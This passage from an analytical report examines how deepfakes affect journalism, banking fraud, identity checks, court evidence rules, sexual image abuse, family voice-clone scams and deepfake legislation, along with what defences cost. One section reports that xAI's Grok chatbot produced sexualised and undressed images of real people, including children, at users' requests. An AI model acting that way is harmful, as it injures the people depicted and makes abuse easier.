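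The video results are also old, since the last survey took place in November 2022, before realistic video generators were widely available. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* warns that false claims of deepfakes could become more effective as people learn about the technology.

A newer experiment did find a benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, supposedly while drunk. Those who then read a false deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.1 to 4.4 out of 7, depending on the politician, against about 3.0 among those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. But an apology confirms the drunkenness,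 so it may have lowered the ratings by itself. Schiff and colleagues' video tests used silence as the comparison, so the two results are compatible, and politicians may still gain little by claiming a video is a deepfake instead of saying nothing.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public mostly distrusted his claim, and that some people cited his reputation as a reason.

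Newsrooms can limit the damage from both kinds of lie by fact-checking them. Schiff and her colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check can eliminate the liar's gain. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fabricated scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the harm. People's trust in video thus makes true footage hard to deny and false footage more damaging.

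### What was a recording ever worth?

Philosophers disagree about where that trust comes from. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), argues that a video carries a lot of information if it is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 1% chance that a minister took a bribe. A real bribe would produce a clip half the time, and a fake clip would appear for one innocent minister in 1,000. A clip is then 500 times as likely if the minister is guilty, so seeing one raises the chance of guilt to 83%. If fakes appear for one innocent minister in 20, the same clip raises it only to 9%. On this view, deepfakes harm knowledge even when nobody believes them, because they make genuine clips weaker evidence.

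Regina Rini is concerned about how deepfakes affect testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers hers the more substantial argument. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they can settle disputes between witnesses, and because the possibility that one exists encourages people to describe events honestly. A minister who knows that someone may have recorded a meeting has a reason not to lie about it. If anyone can dismiss a recording as fake, that reason weakens, even for meetings that nobody recorded.

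Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always relied on both the camera and the people who filmed, edited and published the footage. They trusted those people to follow social norms, such as not passing off a staged scene as real. Forgers broke those norms long before AI. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert restaged killings with actors and pasted in the faces of real people. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* also argues that deepfakes are evidence that some people ignore the norms, which is bad news but doesn't change what kind of knowledge a recording can give.

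The two newsroom failures fit Habgood-Coote's account well. ZDF's viewers trusted the broadcaster to know where its pictures came from, and Wired's readers trusted the magazine to know who its writers were. But his history of forgery doesn't fully answer Fallis, whose argument depends on how common fakes are. Fakes are easier to make now that a generator needs only a prompt, whereas Appert needed actors and a studio. Rini's backstop still seemed mostly intact in 2022, when denying video evidence rarely worked, but Müller and Choong's finding that people now doubt more real speech suggests it may be weakening.

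Each view favours different spending. Fallis aims to make fakes rarer or easier to recognise, which supports detectors, watermarks and cameras that sign their pictures. Rini's argument especially supports signed recordings, because they can contradict a powerful witness without anyone having to trust another person's word. Habgood-Coote's supports spending on people and rules, such as verification desks, training, and consequences for those who publish without checking. Wihbey similarly wants platforms to subsidise journalism at arm's length and support local news.

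For an ordinary newsroom, Habgood-Coote's priorities seem right, because neither ZDF nor Wired needed new technology to avoid its mistake. Those priorities help less where reporters can't go. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations if we can’t trust our eyes* recounts how open-source investigation became prominent during the Arab Spring and the Syrian civil war, when reporting on the ground was too dangerous. Investigators there often had to judge footage by landmarks and shadows, which a forger can now copy from a real photograph. In such places, a camera that can sign a picture without revealing who took it may help more than another editor in the newsroom.

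## What adaptation costs and who pays

Callbacks, payment holds and identity checks take up honest people's time, and some honest people fail them. Detectors cost money and can lead to false accusations. British banking again has the most complete figures, from the evaluation of its refund rule.

### The bill for Britain's refund rule

Frontier Economics estimates that the rule raised payment firms' costs by £44 million to £56 million a year. Of this, £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. The figures are rough because they are scaled up from a survey of 17 firms, which struggled to separate the rule's costs from what they might have spent anyway.

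Refunds cost the industry no more in total than before. Firms refunded a larger share of losses, which added about £39 million, but there were fewer losses to refund, which saved about the same amount. Individual firms fared very differently, with one firm's yearly refunds falling by £14 million and another's rising by £18 million. At one firm, the increase equalled 2.6% of revenue. Tred, a British financial technology company, blamed the rule for its closure in 2025, although Frontier Economics found no clear rise in closures across the market.

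The next table compares these costs with the fall in fraud. Frontier Economics' calculation ends at the second total. The last two rows subtract the regulator's earlier forecast of what delays and extra steps would cost customers.

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic fraud | +73 |
| Payment firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in frauds that victims have yet to report | +18 |
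| Rise in fraud through international transfers, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit** | **−4 to +8** |
| Delays and extra steps for customers | −6 to −25 |
| **Net benefit** | **−29 to +2** |

The final range is probably too pessimistic. It includes the whole rise in international fraud as a cost of the rule, and it excludes the benefits of preventing fraud that would otherwise have grown and of sparing perhaps 29,600 people a year lasting distress. But it also excludes any fraud that moved to cryptocurrency exchanges. Whether the rule pays for itself depends largely on how much fraud it prevented rather than moved.

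Payment firms may not bear the full cost of refunds. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* warns that companies handling payments between businesses often pass refund costs on to their corporate customers, which gives these companies less reason to prevent fraud. Online platforms and phone companies pay none of the refunds, although frauds that begin on platforms or with calls and texts account for about 61% of losses. The regulator planned to open a formal consultation on its policy in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

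### Honest payments and closed accounts

Nobody knows how many legitimate payments British firms delay. Frontier Economics received no comparable figures on holds or false alarms, so it relied mainly on interviews and surveys. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it had held more payments at first but now released them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones.

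Businesses worry most, because a hold can stop wages or supplies. If the furniture maker's bank holds a genuine payment for three days, the timber may arrive late. Small obstacles can also put customers off. When one bank began asking people to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop directly from their account, the share who completed the payment fell by about 10 percentage points. Still, the number of fast bank transfers grew by 12% in the rule's first year, and the financial ombudsman received few complaints about delays.

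Some customers lose access to their accounts as well as time. Firms have frozen or closed accounts that they suspect of receiving stolen money. A consumer group described the effect of a freeze on a woman who could hardly leave home and depended on online banking. One large bank acknowledged that it might close some customers' accounts, though not automatically. Other banks have restricted payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics judged the risk of people losing access to banking to be limited so far, but much of its evidence came from the firms that make these decisions. A count of closed accounts, and of those restored on appeal, would be more convincing.

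### When the identity check fails

Identity checks are hardest on people who lack what the checks require. A code sent by post, which NIST allows, is no use to someone without a stable address, and a digital wallet requires a phone. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 90% of American adults had a smartphone, but only 76% of those aged 65 or over did.

The best-measured evidence comes from India's Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. In Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a scheme that supplied 15 million people with subsidised grain. The state randomly chose the areas where ration shops would first have to verify customers' identities, usually by fingerprint. The researchers reported in 2020 that the requirement alone did not reduce theft from the scheme, but people who had not already linked an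 Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10% less on average.

The state later used the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them. Theft then fell sharply, but genuine recipients also got less food.

The same economists had found better results in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards for pensions and public works wages. Payments became faster and officials stole less, without any measurable loss of access. The state let people without a card keep collecting their money, which probably helped, although the two schemes also differed in other ways.

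The 10% figure does not apply to a bank or an election office, because Jharkhand's shops often had poor internet connections and much of the theft came from shopkeepers handing out too little grain, which a fingerprint check on the customer can't prevent. The pattern of harm is more likely to apply. The average recipient lost little, while people with incomplete paperwork lost a lot. Even near-universal enrolment can leave out the same groups. A 2019 survey by the consultancy Dalberg found that about 95% of Indian adults had Aadhaar, but 30% of homeless people did not.

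Institutions can reduce this harm by keeping a manual alternative. Fraudsters can exploit that alternative too, so it needs trained staff, and institutions should include those staff in the cost of a digital system.

### Who can afford an expert?

A forensic examination of a recording can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Delfino. The winner usually can't recover that money, because a 1987 Supreme Court decision generally limits federal courts to awarding small attendance and travel payments for an expert. If a judge appoints a neutral expert, the two sides typically split the bill. Suppose the furniture maker and its timber supplier are fighting over a $20,000 invoice, and an examination of the disputed call costs $30,000 (both figures are invented). It wouldn't make sense for either company to pay for the examination, even if it were certain to win.

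The cost of checking whether a video is fake can fall on someone facing prosecution. In 2021 police accused Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother, of making deepfakes to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. She denied it but couldn't afford to have the files examined. A private firm volunteered to analyse them after the case attracted press attention, and prosecutors later admitted that they couldn't prove the videos were fake.

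Delfino proposes that whoever introduces a deepfake, or alleges one, should normally pay the initial cost of analysis. A judge could shift the cost to the other side or the court if that person was acting in good faith and couldn't afford it. Delfino told NAPCO that in criminal cases the government should pay for the analysis when it wants to rely on a disputed video, but it may not have the resources. The proposal would discourage idle accusations, but a poor person faced with an actual deepfake would have to persuade the judge to shift the cost before contesting the evidence, and a court without a budget for experts could offer little help.

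Draft Rule 901(c), the proposed two-step test for suspected deepfakes, could also hurt people whose only evidence is a phone recording. For example, a tenant without a lawyer might have recorded a landlord's threat. If the landlord produced enough evidence that the recording was fabricated, the tenant's testimony alone would ordinarily not get it admitted. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's drafter, Daniel Capra, has suggested a list of facts that could support such a challenge, including missing metadata and the lack of an original file.

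Genuine recordings often lack both their metadata and the original phone, because messaging apps can strip metadata and people replace their phones. Brinsa expects whoever holds a file's history to have the advantage. A landlord with a commercial security system probably has better records than the tenant. The judge would still have to decide whether the missing data suggested fabrication, and a sensible judge would ask whether there was an innocent explanation.

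Draft Rule 707, which covers openly AI-generated output that a party offers without an expert, has divided people who all say they want fair trials. The Justice Department opposed it in a letter reproduced in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The department argued that an opponent could challenge the output after the deadline for naming experts, and that very few litigants can afford to hire one just in case. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender service in Idaho, supports the rule. She says police witnesses already present software's conclusions without being able to explain them, so the defence has nobody useful to cross-examine.

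Both descriptions seem accurate. Adopting Rule 707 would burden the party offering AI output, while not adopting it burdens the party challenging that output. In criminal cases, the prosecution usually offers the output and has more money than most defendants, so Owens's argument is stronger there. In civil cases, either side could be the poorer one.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a litigation group, shared the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the proposed rule's wording would let more of it in. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question.

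At a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Thomas Allman warned about the consequences of acting too early. He had spent years on a federal rule about electronic evidence that rulemakers adopted in 2006 and had to rewrite by 2015. In the meantime, litigants had to work with a rule that its own supporters came to consider a mistake.

### Keeping the public out

Fear of fakes can also become a reason for secrecy. In June 2026 Robert Conrad, the secretary of the federal courts' policymaking body, wrote to the Senate opposing cameras in federal courtrooms. He argued that deepfakes of court proceedings could damage witnesses' reputations, help criminals commit fraud and add to threats against judges, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras*. A Senate committee advanced two camera bills that month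 anyway. One would let trial and appeals judges allow cameras, and the other would require the Supreme Court to allow them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cameras in Courtroom Legislation Advanced by Senate Committee* (2026) reports.

The judiciary also said the change would be expensive. The campaign group Fix the Court (2026) disputes this and points out that the top courts of all 50 states allow video.

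Conrad's argument against courtroom cameras is more convincing for witnesses than for judges. The Supreme Court already broadcasts live audio of its arguments, which is all a forger needs to clone a justice's voice. A witness who is a private citizen may have no public recordings, but a judge could keep the camera off that witness. Banning cameras would also leave the public without an official video to compare with a fake one.

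Other precautions can shut out newcomers. An editor who commissioned only familiar writers would have avoided the invented freelancer Margaux Blanchard, but would also have rejected every real beginner. When the computer science conference STOC stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, unknown researchers lost some protection from reviewers who favour famous researchers.

### What detectors cost

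Detectors are cheap per item. Ant International's image detector would need about 500 chips to check 100 million uploads a day. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $9 million a year, or a fortieth of a cent per upload. Licences can also be affordable for large institutions. California State University paid the software company Turnitin an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, according to the news site CalMatters. There is no good public figure for the cost of retraining detectors each time new generators appear.

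The harm from false accusations can far exceed the price of detection software. In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven text detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may do better, but even one with a low overall error rate can have a high error rate for a particular group.

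Even a low error rate affects many people at a large university. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 after calculating that a false positive rate of 1% would have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. At Australian Catholic University, where most suspected cheating cases in 2024 involved AI, about a quarter of referrals were dismissed, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. One nursing student waited six months to clear her name. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that freelance writers had also lost clients over false alarms.

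These errors do more harm than a mistaken payment hold because the institution treats the alarm as evidence of guilt. A supplier who gets an unnecessary callback loses a few minutes but isn't accused of cheating.

### Ten thousand changes of account

The next comparison shows when callbacks are worth their cost. Suppose companies like the furniture maker receive 10,000 requests to change a supplier's bank details. All the figures are invented, except that the loss per fraud is close to the FBI's average:

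- Five requests are frauds that would succeed without a check, and each would cost $120,000.
- One of the five uses a cloned voice.
- A callback takes ten minutes of staff time, costs $6 and stops 80% of frauds.
- A detector costs 50 cents a call, catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of human voices.

| | No check | Call everyone back | Call back only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
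| **Staff time** | $0 | $60,000 | about $1,200 |
| **Fraud losses** | $600,000 | $120,000 | $508,800 |
| **Total** | $600,000 | $180,000 | about $515,000 |
| **Honest requests delayed** | 0 | 9,995 | about 200 |

Calling everyone back is by far the cheapest, although it delays about 2,500 honest requests for every fraud it stops. Even a perfect detector would only reduce the last total to about $509,000, because four of the five fraudsters use their own voices. Relying on alarms would be cheaper only if more than 93% of the frauds used cloned voices. The FBI links 1% of losses to AI, so that seems unlikely even if most cases go unrecognised.

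Each callback costs $6. Calling everyone back would remain cheaper than having no check until that cost, including the cost of the delay to the supplier, reached $48.

Which policy is cheapest depends on the fraud rate. If only one request in 20,000 were a fraud, the expected total per 10,000 requests would be $60,000 with no check, $72,000 with universal callbacks and about $57,000 with callbacks only after an alarm. Universal callbacks become the cheapest choice at about 0.7 frauds per 10,000 requests. A change of bank details may well be that risky, but a routine payment to an account the firm has used for years probably isn't. A firm that records its attempted frauds, including the ones it stops, can work out which requests justify a call.

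## Harms that pass through no institution's decision

The calculation for the furniture maker applies only where a clerk has to act before the fraudster gets anything. No one plays that role when teenagers share a fake nude of a classmate, or when a grandfather hears what sounds like his granddaughter crying on the phone. Critics of hardening can object that such fakes cause harm without any court, bank, newsroom or election office acting on them, as can a fake that persuades a voter directly.

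### Images that harm even when everyone knows they are fake

Sexual deepfakes are common. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, based on surveys in 11 countries, that someone had turned images of at least 1.2 million children into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues, 2.2% of the more than 16,000 adults surveyed in ten countries reported that someone had made sexual deepfakes of them. The true figures may be higher, because victims don't always find out.

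People can now make such an image with a single request to a chatbot. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photos of others, putting them in bikinis or otherwise undressing them. Some of the targets were children, as Masnick recounts on Techdirt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material.

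A detector can do little for a girl whose classmates already know that a picture of her is fake, because they have still seen it and can still send it on. Proof that the picture was fake would help her more if her parents or an employer believed she had posed for it.

Software can also help remove copies without judging whether an image is synthetic. With the free service StopNCII, the victim's phone or computer calculates a hash of the image, and only the hash goes to participating companies, which look for matches. Microsoft reported that by the end of August 2024 it had used this method to act on almost 269,000 images in its Bing search engine.

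Since May 2025, the US Take It Down Act has made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or realistic fakes, so a defendant gains little by arguing that a fake is genuine. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. According to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a good-faith statement that the subject didn't consent, so the victim doesn't have to prove that AI made the picture.

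The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. In May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains to victims what to do if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours. It also scheduled an event for librarians in December, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). These are early steps, and good public figures on removal times or wrongful removals are lacking, so it is too soon to judge how well the law works.

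A small experiment on a single platform suggests that a legal duty can change what a platform does. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. Copyright law gave X a strong reason to act on a valid notice, while no comparable federal law then covered intimate images.

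Removal is itself a decision point, and someone could have a lawful image removed by falsely claiming to be its unwilling subject. The Act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the request, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a cautious platform will delete when in doubt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of this before the law passed. Some wrongful removals seem acceptable for the sake of speed when the images are intimate, but they would be much harder to justify for political speech.

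The Act also covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

### A relative who needs money now

In a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money at once. According to the Washington Post, in 2022 the FTC received more than 5,100 reports of phone scams by people posing as friends or family, with losses of about $11 million. Those figures don't separate cloned voices from human ones, and many victims never report the scam.

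Surveys give far larger numbers. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 28% of British adults, or about 15 million people, believed that a scammer using a cloned voice had targeted them in the previous year. Most of them had no reliable way to tell how the voice was made. According to Crowell's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on deepfakes and fraud against older people in July 2026. There is still no good estimate of how much AI adds to these losses.

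Fraudsters can run the scam without AI. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a phone scam that allegedly took $21 million from older people in more than 40 states. According to prosecutors, one caller posed as a grandchild under arrest after a car crash, another posed as the grandchild's lawyer and sometimes claimed that a court had forbidden anyone to discuss the case, and an accomplice then came to the door to collect the bail money. A detector of AI-generated audio would not flag these calls if the voices were human.

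A warning about a synthetic voice could still help a frightened grandparent who has no colleague to consult. But most calls from relatives are genuine, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, and a false alarm during a real emergency could be serious.

The FBI advised families in December 2024 to agree on a secret word or phrase. A fraudster can't learn the word from a voice sample, and the word works against human impostors too. No trials seem to have tested whether families with a code word lose less money. Research on the security questions that websites used to ask gives a rough idea of the difficulties. Stuart Schechter, A. J. Bernheim Brush and Serge Egelman found in 2009 that people forgot 20% of their own answers within six months, and that acquaintances could guess 17% of them.

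Suppose a real relative forgets the code word 20% of the time and a fraudster never knows it. A wrong answer is then 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely from a fraudster. If the odds of fraud were even before the question, they are now 5 to 1, which leaves a one-in-six chance that the caller is a relative in trouble. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to hang up and ring the relative's own number, which a family can do without having agreed on anything in advance. If the caller claims that the police have taken the phone, another family member may know where the relative is.

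Call labelling depends on the phone company instead of the family. Large American phone companies have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN since June 2021. The company where a call starts signs a statement of how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The statement doesn't cover the voice, and it can be wrong about the number. Lingo Telecom gave its highest rating to the 2024 robocalls in President Biden's cloned voice, although the displayed number belonged to a former state party chair who had nothing to do with them.

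Complaints to the FTC about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Labelling may have contributed, but so may lawsuits against robocallers. Telemarketing complaints are also weak evidence about scams that target families.

### Rumours, and who acts on them

Fakes that circulate among private individuals are the hardest to count. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, about 13% of American school principals reported bullying that involved AI deepfakes during the 2023–24 or 2024–25 school year. Good figures for adults are lacking.

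Detection can help here, because victims are often harmed by people believing the fake. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, and the school district temporarily removed him from the school. Forensic experts found signs of AI in the recording, and in April police arrested the school's athletic director. He later entered a plea without admitting guilt and was jailed for four months. The analysis helped clear the principal, but only after months of suspicion.

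A false accusation of fakery can be just as damaging. Gizmodo reports that at a press conference in March 2021, the district attorney in the Pennsylvania cheerleading case accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes. Another teenager told him that day that the disputed video was real, according to court documents that Gizmodo obtained. The teenager later swore that she had seen someone film it.

In both cases an institution made the rumour worse by acting on it. The Maryland district could have traced the recording before removing the principal, though it also had to consider angry parents and his safety. The Pennsylvania prosecutor could have questioned everyone at the sleepover before calling the press. Hardening can therefore reduce some of this harm, but it does nothing about what neighbours or classmates say to one another.

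### When AI becomes part of the offence

Legislators can bring back the problem of detecting AI by making its use part of a crime. Since January 2025 it has been a felony in New Hampshire to knowingly create or share a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or defame them, among other purposes. The definition in the New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* covers any digital alteration that makes someone appear to say or do something they never did. The use of AI matters because the law exempts work that depends substantially on a person impersonating someone else "without reliance on artificial intelligence".

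Suppose a man dubs false words onto a video of his neighbour. The exemption probably applies if a good mimic spoke the words, but it doesn't if software cloned the neighbour's voice, even though the damage is the same. A defendant who claims to have used a mimic can therefore turn the trial into a dispute about how the audio was made.

Prosecutors first used the law against Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider. They accused him of posting police body-camera footage with an officer's voice digitally manipulated. In the video, the officer seemed to call Cole the best at what he does and to enjoy watching his stunts, according to the local newspaper The Laconia Daily Sun. Martin's *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* reports that a jury found Cole not guilty of two felony counts in September 2026.

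*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content came from AI. That is possible, but jurors don't have to give reasons, and The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Cole's lawyer had argued before the trial that the video was protected satire or parody. Jurors may also have doubted that Cole meant to embarrass the officer by making him appear to praise some stunts. The police had the original footage for comparison, so prosecutors wouldn't necessarily have needed a detector to prove that the video had been altered.

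Steve Kramer had admitted orchestrating the Biden robocalls, according to Ramer (2025) in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, so his acquittal is no better as evidence of a detection problem.

By contrast, New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH Rep. Bryan Morse convicted of sharing private sexual images without consent* (2026) reports a conviction in November for an offence that depends on whether the victim consented. The facts of the Cole and Morse cases differ too much for the verdicts to show which kind of law works better. But a law based on consent avoids a technical argument that has little to do with the victim's injury. New Hampshire could move closer to such a law by removing AI from its exemption and keeping the protection for satire.

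Victims in New Hampshire can also sue under the state's *Civil Actions for Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, so doubts about a recording's origin should matter less than in a criminal trial.

Congress may face the same drafting problem. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* describes a bill that would let people report AI-generated deepfakes for removal. Some senators questioned the bill on free speech grounds. If the final law covers only AI-generated material, platforms will have to decide whether disputed content is AI-generated, which detectors often get wrong.

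### Platforms, phone networks and payment firms

Supporters of hardening can reply that these harms do pass through institutions, just not the ones people usually have in mind.

| Institution | What it decides | How it could harden the decision | What would get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social platform** | Whether to keep an image up | Remove it on the subject's signed request | Copies on phones and in emails |
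| **App store or web host** | Whether to carry a "nudify" tool | Refuse tools that undress people | Models that run on a home computer |
| **Phone network** | Whether to connect a call and show its number | Block calls with false numbers | Calls from a genuine number |
| **Bank** | Whether to release money | Question and delay unusual withdrawals | Cash already in the house |

Some of these decisions have had large effects. MrDeepFakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes with tens of thousands of videos, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. The provider did not need a detector, because the site openly advertised what it offered. Indicator examined 85 nudify websites that year and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A few companies could therefore disrupt much of this trade, though some sites would move to other providers.

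Phone networks can act on messages too. Singapore set up a registry in March 2022 to stop fraudsters from sending texts under the names of registered organisations. Text scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to the country's media regulator. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because a wave of texts impersonating one bank had made late 2021 unusually bad.

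The reply is most convincing for family scams, because the fraudster still has to get paid. A bank clerk who asks why an 80-year-old wants $9,000 in cash may stop the scam without hearing the call. Some British victims can also get a refund if they paid by bank transfer.

The case for placing defences outside the model is least convincing for sexual images, because a platform usually acts after people have seen them. A whole school can see a picture within 48 hours, and removing it then can only limit further spread. Controls on the generator therefore matter more here than they do for bank fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model because a model often can't distinguish a fraudster's request from a marketer's, but it needs much less context to refuse a request to undress a stranger in a photo.

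Minnesota has tried to require such controls with a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick condemns the apps but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower ban might survive in court, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model at home and sends the picture in a private message.
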